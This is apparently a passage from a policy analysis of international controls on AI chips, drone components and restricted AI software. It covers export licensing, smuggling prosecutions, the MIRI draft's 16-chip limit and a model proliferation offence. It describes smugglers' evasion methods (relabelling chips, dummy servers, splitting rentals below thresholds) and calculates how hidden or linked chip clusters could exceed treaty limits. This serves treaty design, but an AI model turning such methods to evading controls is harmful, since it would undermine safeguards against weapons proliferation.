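Controls on chip-making equipment take the longest to work, but each machine they keep from a factory would have produced chips for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American controls to equipment made entirely abroad. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the rule covers foreign equipment that contains any chip of US origin, and exporters should presume that all such equipment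 does. The United States can therefore restrict a Dutch or Japanese company's sales to China, which is effective but gives allies a reason to resent the whole system. A treaty could get the same coverage with the agreement of the Netherlands and Japan.

The machines also need regular maintenance, so the supplier's government keeps some control after delivery. An earlier version of the Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have banned foreign toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the final version only requires them to ask for permission.

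### The licensing procedure step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a data centre in Malaysia. The most detailed current model for handling such a sale is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

The seller first classifies the item. American rules rate chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly operations per second multiplied by the bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the H100 a score of 15,832, high enough to put it on the control list. A chip with a published specification is easy to classify, but a drone is harder if its autonomy depends on the software loaded onto it.

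Next, the seller identifies the end user, which for a data centre includes its customers. Under the November rule, the seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides more than 12 million points of computing power (758 H100s) to companies that are based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or that have a parent there. A seller that is aware of a high probability of this counts as knowing it. If the data centre refuses to describe its customers, the seller is presumed to know, unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This presumption is worth copying, because without it a seller benefits from not asking about customers.

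The third step is to assess the risk of diversion, where the goods end up with someone other than the declared user. The rule names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as high-risk countries. Sales there need a licence whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient is American or has an American parent and the seller files monthly reports. Our Malaysian sale therefore needs a licence. Officials can also compare the order with the power supply at the buyer's site. In ordinary eight-chip servers, 1,000 H100s draw up to about 1.3 megawatts, so a buyer whose site has a 200-kilowatt connection is probably sending them elsewhere.

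Officials usually attach conditions to the licences they grant. A US rule of January 2026, for example, sets extensive conditions on sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists independent testing of the chips in the United States, adequate security on the customer's part and disclosure of certain remote users. iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* adds that sales to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers and that the buyers may not use the chips for military purposes. Although a laboratory can confirm what a chip does before export, nobody can easily confirm what it computes two years later in a Chinese data centre, so the ban on military use relies heavily on the buyer's honesty.

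Checks after delivery have to establish that the goods are still at the location named in the licence. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, US prosecutors say that two brokers filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working servers before an inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China. Inspectors could detect such a substitution by switching on a random sample of servers and having each chip answer a cryptographic challenge with a secret key stored in the silicon.

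The time a chip takes to reply to a server also limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply proves little because networks are often slow. A chip that stops replying may be broken, offline or stolen, so someone has to check in person.

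The last step is to control re-export and changes of use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the seller has to tell the data centre that it needs US permission if it later starts supplying restricted customers with computing power above the threshold. For weapons, the seller's government normally requires the buyer to promise in writing not to pass them on. Such promises do not always work. In 2020, camera systems that Canada had licensed for Turkish drones turned up in Azerbaijan's war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Canada suspended the exports that October and cancelled the permits in April 2021, after the war had ended.

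### Why missile thresholds miss small drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 states, uses range and payload thresholds to control exports of complete systems. Its strictest category covers rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and there is a strong presumption that members will refuse to export them. The payload threshold was chosen to cover systems able to carry a simple nuclear warhead. A less strict category includes uncrewed aircraft with a range of at least 300 kilometres, regardless of payload, and members decide on those exports case by case.

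A small attack drone that carries 2 kilograms for 15 kilometres has 1/250 of the payload and 1/20 of the range set by the regime's thresholds. Fifty drones carrying 10 kilograms each can deliver 500 kilograms, but the thresholds apply to each aircraft separately. They also don't cover autonomy, which a software update can add without changing range or payload.

One entry comes closer to what a drafter needs. It covers uncrewed aircraft of any range that can fly autonomously or out of the operator's sight and that have an aerosol sprayer with a tank of more than 20 litres. It is meant to guard against chemical and biological attacks. Because the entry combines two functions, it covers short-range aircraft that the main thresholds miss, but also many large crop sprayers.

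Governments can also loosen a threshold without amending it. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones in the stricter category that flew slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the large armed Reaper, as though they belonged to the milder one. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft. There is a reasonable argument for both changes, since China was selling armed drones to customers that Washington had refused. But the regime's other members had not agreed to either. A treaty should specify who may interpret its thresholds and require parties to report any sale that relies on a new interpretation.

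### The Arms Trade Treaty and software

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, has the widest membership of any treaty on conventional arms transfers. It covers eight categories:

- battle tanks;
- armoured combat vehicles;
- large-calibre artillery;
- combat aircraft;
- attack helicopters;
- warships;
- missiles and their launchers;
- small arms and light weapons.

Parties may not authorise a transfer if they know that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, they must weigh the risk of serious violations of humanitarian and human rights law, and refuse if that risk is overriding. They must also take measures to prevent diversion.

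The treaty covers an autonomous weapon if it belongs to one of the treaty's categories, regardless of who or what selects the target. A large armed drone, for example, is a combat aircraft. A commercial quadcopter is not a weapon at the time of sale, and the treaty does not cover a grenade release added later.

The Arms Trade Treaty barely covers software, which its text doesn't mention, nor does it mention technology. Article 4 covers parts and components only when the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a listed weapon. A government could argue that a targeting program shipped with a kit of parts is one of the components, but that argument fails for a program sent alone or an update to a drone the buyer already owns. Parties may add software to their national control lists, and many do because they follow Wassenaar's lists, but the treaty doesn't require it. The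 United States signed the treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it, and Russia never signed. A new protocol on weapon software could reuse the treaty's risk assessment, which is well drafted, but would need its own definition of what it covers.

### Sixteen chips and how long they take

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit supports the treaty's training-compute thresholds because a small cluster takes a long time to reach them.

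The calculation is simple. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run, a little less than the half assumed earlier. Sixteen chips therefore manage 16 × 0.4 × 10^15, or 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate they need:

- 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach the draft's lower threshold, where approval and monitoring begin;
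- 10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years, to reach the upper threshold, above which training is banned.

A hidden group could thus exceed the lower threshold in under three weeks, and the draft accepts this. Exceeding the upper threshold would be impractical because the group's chips would be obsolete long before the run ended.

As chips improve, it takes fewer of them to reach the limit. If the parties convert by processing performance, a standard server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 18 H100s, so a university with one such machine would need monitoring. Raising the limit would exempt the university, but it would also allow a hidden group more computing power. Neither limit would affect the target recogniser in the earlier example, which a single H100 could train in a little over six hours.

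If ten groups with 16 chips each work together, the time needed falls from five years to six months, and sixty groups would need about one month. Chips in different cities exchange data slowly, but this is much less of an obstacle than it was. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 14 servers spread over three continents. Each server held eight H100s, half of what the MIRI limit allows. Training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment, and the model learned from about a trillion fragments, so the run used about 6 × 10^22 operations, six times the draft's lower threshold.

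A treaty therefore has to count all the chips that work on one job, wherever they are. The November rule does something similar by adding up "linked data centers", including those with only a digital link. These links are harder to find than to define. Two H100 servers draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers, so electricity records won't reveal a site that small. Long-running, regular traffic between the sites might, but only if someone is monitoring the network.

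Inspectors have a better chance of noticing that chips are missing from the total. If manufacturers have shipped the equivalent of 10 million H100s and owners have registered 9.8 million, the missing 200,000 are only 2 per cent of the total, but together they could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours. The parties would therefore need very accurate production records, and an explanation for every large batch of chips that an owner reports as scrapped.

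### Renting computers abroad

Companies that cannot buy chips can rent them, as Chinese companies did on a large scale in Southeast Asia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The November rule avoids this problem by controlling what happens to the hardware after delivery. If a data centre abroad starts providing computing power to restricted customers above the threshold, the change of use counts as a transfer and needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

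WilmerHale doubts that existing law gives BIS the power to impose all of this. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would expressly grant the power. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), but the Senate has not. BIS now also says that a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power, and it invites companies to report past violations. The lawyers at National Law Review are understandably scornful of a prohibition that nobody had noticed for three years. Here too, a treaty should expressly name the act it controls.

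The rule has gaps that a treaty would need to close. It doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at each one. If it secretly linked the chips, the providers might never find out. The rule also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, so a data centre needs a way to confirm that its customer runs nothing else.

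The threshold reflects Washington's aim of keeping a rival behind, which differs from MIRI's aim. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s complete 10^24 operations in about 38 days, so the United States lets Chinese companies rent, without a licence, enough computing power to do what the MIRI draft bans for everyone. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would look at what the chips are doing, and the customer's nationality would matter much less.

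### Smuggling and licensed sales

The sanctions on Russia are the largest recent test of controls on ordinary electronics. In 2022 researchers at RUSI examined 27 Russian weapon systems from the war in Ukraine and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10 per cent lower than before the sanctions. Most came through intermediaries in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

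The sanctions made these goods more expensive. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that between 2021 and 2024 the prices of export-controlled goods from China rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and by 9 per cent for others. Russia could afford the increase, but an insurgent group might not be able to, so the same control may work better against a poor buyer than against a large state.

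AI chips cost far more per item and have fewer sellers, but smugglers have still moved them in bulk. In a case US prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, Haochun Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*, they had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s over about seven months. At $27,000 a chip, that is almost 6,000 chips, or about 370 times the MIRI limit. Prosecutors allege that others in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared the chips as generic computer parts.

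The warehouse of dummy servers belongs to the largest case so far. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought, though press reports often describe all of it as smuggled. The broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that he pleaded to four counts, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives September 2027 as his sentencing date. A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, a sales manager is a fugitive, and Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

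Sentences can be light. A California court gave one defendant a year and a day, although the main conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). These cases can't show how much smuggling goes undetected. The office of the senator behind a bill to reward informants cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The bill would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, which seems a good use of the money, since warehouse staff and freight agents see things that customs officers don't.

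Governments can also license the export of more chips than smugglers move. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese firms between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $24 billion, almost ten times the value of all the servers in the Super Micro case. Some 31 per cent were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's armed forces. Few of the chips had arrived by July, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China, so the approvals overstate deliveries. Even so, they suggest that smuggling convictions are a poor measure of how well a control works. A treaty should require parties to publish the quantities they approve, refuse and confirm as delivered.

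Congress was close to tightening the rules in early December 2026. Eastland reports that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the more advanced Blackwell generation of chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Match Act concerns chip-making equipment. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to detect diversion, such as location tracking.

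The semiconductor industry's association had called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, but weeks later it announced that certain cloud customers abroad would have to install its software, which can track processors' locations. Infeasibility is therefore no longer a strong objection to tracking, although vulnerability to tampering still is. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a blog post on the March version of the bill, points out that the bill would let officials choose "periodic" audits instead of tracking. Given the dummy servers,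 audits that owners can anticipate are hard to defend.

The November rule also formally removed the January 2025 framework, including its 4E091 control on model weights. The United States now restricts the chips that run the most advanced models but has no standing entry for the models themselves on its export control list.

### Do controls speed up domestic substitutes?

Export restrictions give buyers a reason to make the restricted goods themselves. When Canada stopped exporting cameras for Turkey's drones in October 2020, the Turkish manufacturer tested a drone with a Turkish camera the following month. A local firm had been developing the camera for years, and the drone manufacturer became its customer because of the embargo.

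The Trump administration has used the same argument to justify selling H200s to China, saying that Chinese companies will put less effort into replacing American chips if they can buy decent ones. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes how Chinese firms stepped up work on their own AI chips after the first American bans in 2022, and how Huawei's Ascend 910C became good enough for many uses.

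There is also good evidence against this. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, which they would have been unlikely to do if local chips had been nearly as good and available in quantity. China also started its large state fund for chip-making in 2014, eight years before the bans, so it already wanted independence. When Washington offered the H200, Chinese regulators considered making companies buy local chips as a condition of importing American ones. If they impose that condition, selling American chips won't slow the development of Chinese ones much, and it will give China more computing power.

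The size of the controls' effect on Huawei is uncertain because nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without them. It is easier to judge how long a buyer needs to develop a substitute, which depends on the product. A camera or a flight controller takes months if a local firm has already started. An advanced chip takes years, because its maker also needs equipment that very few companies supply. This favours controlling chips and chip-making equipment together, since a ban on chips alone creates a large market for local factories and leaves them free to buy the equipment. For drone parts, a drafter should assume that any state with an electronics industry will have a replacement within a year or two, and should not make the rest of the treaty depend on the embargo.

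The objection is weaker against the MIRI draft, which would have China as a founding party and track new chips from Chinese factories along with everyone else's. Chinese substitutes would then count towards the same limit of 16. The draft would still have to deal with a state that stays outside and builds its own chip factories, but that would take many years and require large buildings that others could find.

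## Criminalising proliferation and its financing

A licensing system depends on sellers applying for licences. A broker who invents a buyer or an investor who pays for a hidden cluster of chips won't apply, so a state also needs criminal law and some control over financing. GovAI describes the crime as "activities intended to further proliferation", which could cover a great deal, and much of the drafter's work is deciding what a prosecutor has to prove.

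### Crimes, freezing orders and customer checks

Proliferation financing means providing funds or financial services for the prohibited acquisition, development or transfer of a controlled technology. Suppose a trader wires $2 million to a distributor of processors on behalf of an armed group. A state could prosecute the trader, freeze assets or penalise the trader's bank, and each response requires different proof.

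To convict the trader, a prosecutor normally has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he provided the money and that he knew or intended what it was for. Bank records prove the payment, but proof of knowledge has to come from messages, witnesses or lies he told.

A freezing order forbids anyone to move a named person's assets or to pay that person. The authority that issues it usually needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the person belongs to the network, and may rely on intelligence that it would never disclose at a criminal trial. The bank then only has to establish that its customer is on the list, or is owned or controlled by someone who is. The order has no effect on our trader until an authority lists him. It can also cut off an innocent person's money without a trial, so a treaty that uses freezing orders needs a procedure for removing people from the list.

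A bank must find out who owns a customer's business and what the business does. To fine the bank, a supervisor must show that it skipped a check or failed to report a suspicious payment, but need not show that any proliferation took place. If the bank checked properly and the customer deceived it, the bank has done nothing wrong.

A treaty should require each of the three measures separately. If it only obliges parties to "prevent" proliferation financing, one government may pass a criminal law and never enforce it, while another may leave prevention entirely to its banks.

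### What the existing instruments cover

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* binds all UN member states. Paragraph 2 requires them to prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. They must also prohibit attempts, complicity, assistance and financing. Paragraph 3(d) requires them to control exports of "related materials" and the funds and services provided for those exports, with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

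Paragraph 2 therefore covers money for components only if it finances someone's effort to make or acquire a weapon. Otherwise the money falls under the export controls in paragraph 3, where a civil fine is enough. Making it a crime to finance critical materials as such would go further than the rules for nuclear weapons.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A company that buys chips for its own government's weapons programme is outside that definition. This suits a resolution aimed mainly at terrorists and smugglers, but a treaty meant to stop autonomous weapons spreading to more states would need a wider definition.

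Resolution 1540 does not cover AI software as such. Its "means of delivery" are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, such as a drone built to spray nerve agent. Because the resolution classifies weapons by type rather than by how many people they could kill, it does not cover a drone swarm carrying explosives. Russell argues, however, that anyone who can assemble enough small autonomous weapons has a weapon of mass destruction, and that a million of the smallest conceivable ones would fit in a shipping container.

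The resolution could apply to AI in one narrow case. Its "related materials" include technology on national control lists that "could be used" to design the three kinds of weapon. A government that listed a model capable of designing pathogens could argue that the resolution already obliges it to control exports of that model. The argument would not work for a model whose dangers are unrelated to these weapons.

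The 1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism has the best-drafted financing offence. Under Article 2, a person commits a crime by unlawfully and wilfully providing or collecting funds, intending or knowing that they will be used for a terrorist act. Terrorist acts are those covered by earlier treaties listed in an annex, and any other act meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. The prosecutor does not have to show that the funds were used. Attempts and complicity are also crimes, and Article 5 makes companies liable when their managers commit the offence.

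The convention defines "funds" as assets of every kind, but in January 2024 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, that the term covers resources provided for their monetary or financial value, and not the means of carrying out an attack, such as weapons. Giving a group a swarm controller is therefore not financing under this convention. A new treaty needs separate offences for supplying dangerous software or chips and for supplying the money.

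The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and related crimes. Its Recommendation 5 requires countries to make terrorist financing a crime. Recommendation 7, on proliferation, requires them only to freeze the assets of people and companies listed under UN sanctions. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) treats North Korea as the only country still covered by Recommendation 7, though UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 despite Russian and Chinese objections. Since 2020, countries and banks have also had to assess the risk that somebody will breach or evade these freezes.

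FATF has a working definition of proliferation financing but no official one. The report recommends adopting one within five years, because differences between countries hinder cooperation. The working definition concerns weapons of mass destruction and covers dual-use technology only when it is used for such weapons, so, like Resolution 1540, it does not cover AI software as such.

The Security Council could extend its rules to restricted software by passing a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. The Terrorist Financing Convention has an easier formal procedure. Its parties may add a relevant treaty to the annex if that treaty is open to all states, is in force and has been ratified by at least 22 of the convention's parties. The proposal fails only if a third of the parties object within 180 days. However, the addition binds only the states that accept it,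 and many states would deny that a treaty on software exports is "relevant" to terrorism. To cover restricted software, FATF would need either a UN list of people who trade in it or a new recommendation that does not depend on UN lists.

### How the cybercrime treaties deal with software

Two treaties already attach criminal liability to software. The Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention, has been in force since July 2004 and requires its parties to write a list of crimes into national law, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties in June 2026. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention covers the misuse of devices, which include computer programs. Article 11 of the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, reproduced in the European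 Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), follows it closely.

Under Article 11, a prosecutor must prove that the accused obtained, produced, sold, distributed or possessed a program intentionally and without right. The program must be "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. The accused must also have intended somebody to use it for one of those crimes, which excludes a penetration tester who has the same program as a criminal. The article also imposes no liability for acts with another purpose, "such as for the authorized testing or protection" of a system.

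This is a better way to handle dual-use software than the 2013 control on intrusion software, which required licences regardless of intent. But the test of primary purpose would exclude most general-purpose AI. A large model that can find software flaws can also write essays and invoices, so it wasn't designed primarily for hacking. An open-weight model retrained on attack code fits the test better, because whoever retrained it has "adapted" it. A proliferation offence for general-purpose AI would have to drop the test and rely on the treaty's definition of restricted software.

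The Budapest Convention lets a party require possession of several such items before anyone becomes criminally liable. The UN text lets a party opt out of the offence for programs altogether, provided it keeps the part on selling or distributing passwords and similar access data. Azerbaijan has used this right to treat minor cases as non-criminal violations unless they cause serious harm, according to Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the Dutch government's treaty record. A treaty that allowed similar reservations for restricted software could leave its parties with no common offence.

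The UN convention is not yet in force. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. Verdragenbank's table listed 81 signatories at the start of September 2026, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified. The Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* adds 14 signatures that month, including those of India and Indonesia, but no further ratifications. The United States had not signed. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'* reports that Russia's parliament was due to receive the convention, with reservations, by the end of 2026.

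Governments are already discussing a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention that would add offences. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), Russia wants to include the criminal use of AI. China suggests holding companies liable if they provide payment services or technical support that they knew or should have known criminals were using. The European Union, Norway and New Zealand urge restraint. Britain would first ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international rules leave a gap.

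Britain's test is useful for proliferation too. Hacking into a developer's network to steal model weights is already a crime under both conventions. The conventions do not cover an owner of restricted software who willingly gives or sells it to someone who should not have it.

### A model offence

In the draft below, a "restricted system" is an autonomous weapon in the restricted class or, in a treaty on general-purpose AI, a model trained beyond the permitted limits.

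> 1. No one may make, acquire, possess or supply restricted software or critical materials:
>
> a. intending to build or transfer a restricted system without authorisation, or to help someone else do so; or
>
> b. knowing that a particular recipient will do so.
>
> 2. No one may raise, move or provide funds, or provide a financial service, with the intention or knowledge described in paragraph 1. This is an offence even if nobody spends the funds.
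>
> 3. A person who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it.
>
> 4. It is also an offence to attempt these acts, to direct them or knowingly assist them, or to lie to a seller, bank or licensing authority about the end user, the end use or who owns the buyer.
>
> 5. A company is liable if a manager commits an offence for its benefit, or if its managers' failure to supervise allowed an employee to do so.
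>
> 6. Each party shall apply these rules to acts committed wholly or partly on its territory, and to its nationals and companies everywhere. It shall either extradite a suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors.
>
> 7. Good-faith research, journalism, security testing, and contributions or donations to a public software project are not offences unless the prosecution proves the intention in paragraph 1(a).

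**The act.** Possession is the act in paragraph 1 that people are most likely to commit by accident, because computers copy files automatically and an engineer may have restricted code in a forgotten backup. Including it is tolerable only because the prosecutor must also prove a guilty purpose. A party that finds it too broad could criminalise possession only of working copies.

The offence covers restricted software, as listed in the treaty, and critical materials. The materials need a list of types, such as processors, infrared sensors, flight controllers and production equipment, with no performance thresholds. Export lists need thresholds to spare ordinary customers. Here the mental element (what the accused knew or intended) protects those customers, and a threshold would only help a swarm builder choose parts that fall below it.

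**Knowledge or intent.** A distributor might sell 3,000 flight controllers to a toy shop registered last month. If the offence required intent, he would be guilty only if he wanted an armed group to have them. Under a knowledge test, he is guilty if he knew where they were going. He is also guilty under paragraph 3 if he noticed a military address on the shipping papers and told his staff not to ask about it. If the test were that he "should have known", as in the Chinese proposal, he could go to prison for carelessness. That standard is better suited to civil fines on banks and licensed exporters, which have compliance staff and can be expected to make enquiries.

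The words "a particular recipient" in paragraph 1(b) are meant to protect people who publish widely used code. Anyone who maintains popular autopilot software knows that some stranger will use it in a weapon, and without those words, that general knowledge might be enough to convict them.

**Attempt and assistance.** An attempt offence lets the police act before anyone transfers the software. FATF describes an American case in which a trafficker offered uranium and plutonium from Myanmar to an undercover agent, who introduced him to a supposed Iranian general. The trafficker pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to traffic nuclear material. Undercover buyers could test sellers of restricted software in the same way, but they would be more likely to trap innocent people, because software has more legitimate uses than plutonium. For example, a programmer asked for "drone tracking code"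 may think he is helping a film crew.

Paragraph 4, which makes lying an offence, may be the most useful part. FATF reports that prosecutors who could not prove proliferation financing have charged suspects with forgery or obstruction of justice instead. Under paragraph 4, a prosecutor could show the court a false end-user statement without having to prove how the chip was later used.

Some legal systems do not hold companies criminally liable, or do so only for certain crimes. Vietnam declared on ratifying the UN convention that it would apply such liability only as far as its criminal code allows, and might use civil or administrative liability instead. The treaty should accept these alternatives, provided the penalties are large enough to deter companies. In April 2023, for example, British American Tobacco agreed to pay about $509 million to settle its potential civil liability for apparent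 violations of American sanctions on North Korea and on weapons proliferators.

**Jurisdiction.** A programmer in one country can upload code to a server in another for a customer in a third. Under paragraph 6, all three countries could prosecute, so the treaty should require them to consult on which prosecutes first. Many countries also refuse extradition unless the act is a crime in both countries ("dual criminality"). FATF lists the absence of dual criminality among the obstacles to cross-border cases, and a common definition of the offence would remove that obstacle.

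Paragraph 7 excludes research, journalism and testing from the offence rather than making them a defence. If they were only a defence, a journalist who obtained a leaked swarm controller to check that it was genuine might have to prove her innocence at trial. The draft also omits the word "authorised", which the cybercrime treaties use, because independent researchers often find flaws in products without the makers' permission. The drawback is that somebody who gives code to a militia and calls it research may escape conviction unless the prosecutor can prove intent. Paragraph 7 should therefore not excuse anyone from the separate licensing rules, so that the prosecutor can still bring a lesser charge.

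### Innocent buyers

Most chips, sensors and cloud time go to people who plan to use them lawfully. A bank that handles a $25,000 payment to an electronics distributor sees two names, an amount and perhaps an invoice number. The payment looks the same whether it buys a hundred small computers for a university robotics course or for a hundred attack drones.

The same is true of general-purpose AI. On the assumptions used earlier, 80 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, in about a year. Buying the chips at $27,000 each would cost about $2.2 million. Renting them for the year at, say, $2 an hour per chip would cost about $1.4 million, and the invoice would not show what the customer had trained. Payments of this size may stand out in a small firm's account, but they are routine for an AI company.

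The problem is made worse by the rarity of illicit payments, which means that most alerts can be false. In a hypothetical example, a bank processes 10 million payments, of which 100 finance proliferation. Its filter catches 80 per cent of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It therefore finds 80 illicit payments, misses 20 and flags about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one alert in 126 is genuine.

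If a share *b* of payments is illicit, and the filter flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of legitimate payments, the share of alerts that are genuine is *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Because *b* is so small, reducing *f* raises this share far more than increasing *s* does. Catching every illicit payment would raise it only to 1 per cent, while cutting *f* to 0.01 per cent would raise it to 7.4 per cent.

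The bank could also screen fewer payments. Suppose the licensing authority tells it which companies sell listed processors and sensors, and that 100,000 of the payments go to these companies, including 50 illicit ones. The same filter then flags 40 illicit payments and 100 innocent ones, so 29 per cent of alerts are genuine. The bank misses the 50 illicit payments that go to other recipients, but its staff can investigate 140 alerts properly.

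Reviewing the original 10,080 alerts at half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three full-time employees, which a large bank can afford. But an employee may not learn much in half an hour, because the seller has the facts that distinguish a robotics course from a weapons workshop. Russell wants drone manufacturers to know their customers, and he wants governments to watch for people who accumulate components in bulk. If sellers reported large or odd orders, the bank could compare those reports with its own records.

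Banks in the United States seem to find rules about countries easier to apply than rules about goods. In 2022 the authorities asked banks to attach a code to reports on suspected evasion of the export controls on Russia and Belarus, and in 2023 they added a code for evasion of export controls worldwide. FATF reports that banks have used the Russia code more, mainly because those restrictions are broader and the transactions easier to recognise. A treaty on restricted software would be about goods, so its parties should expect fewer useful reports than rules about countries produce.

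### How well the existing rules work

By April 2025, FATF and its regional partners had assessed 194 countries on Recommendation 7. The rules were fully compliant in 26 countries, largely compliant in 79, and partly compliant or non-compliant in 89. Assessors rated the freezing of assets in practice as highly or substantially effective in 32 countries, about 16 per cent. Among FATF's 38 members the share was 45 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among the other countries.

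Of the 105 countries with good rules on paper, only 25 (24 per cent) were effective in practice, compared with seven of the 89 with poor rules (8 per cent). Good legislation seems to help, although richer countries probably have both better laws and better-staffed agencies.

These ratings measure the easiest of the three tasks, freezing the assets of people on a published list. Even that requires someone to keep the list current. FATF notes that the UN has added no one to its North Korea list in almost a decade, and that the expert panel whose reports many governments relied on lost its mandate in 2024. The parties to a treaty on software would have to build their own list and find their own investigators.

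Prosecutions are rarer still. A notable number of countries have not made proliferation financing a crime, and FATF found that examples of effective investigations and prosecutions "remain scarce in 2025". Countries told FATF that they struggled to prove that controlled goods had reached a sanctioned country, or that a payment was connected to proliferation. FATF had listed many of the same obstacles in 2010. Nearly a third of countries did not mention suspicious transaction reports as a way of detecting proliferation financing. FATF thinks this may be because it is not a crime under their law.

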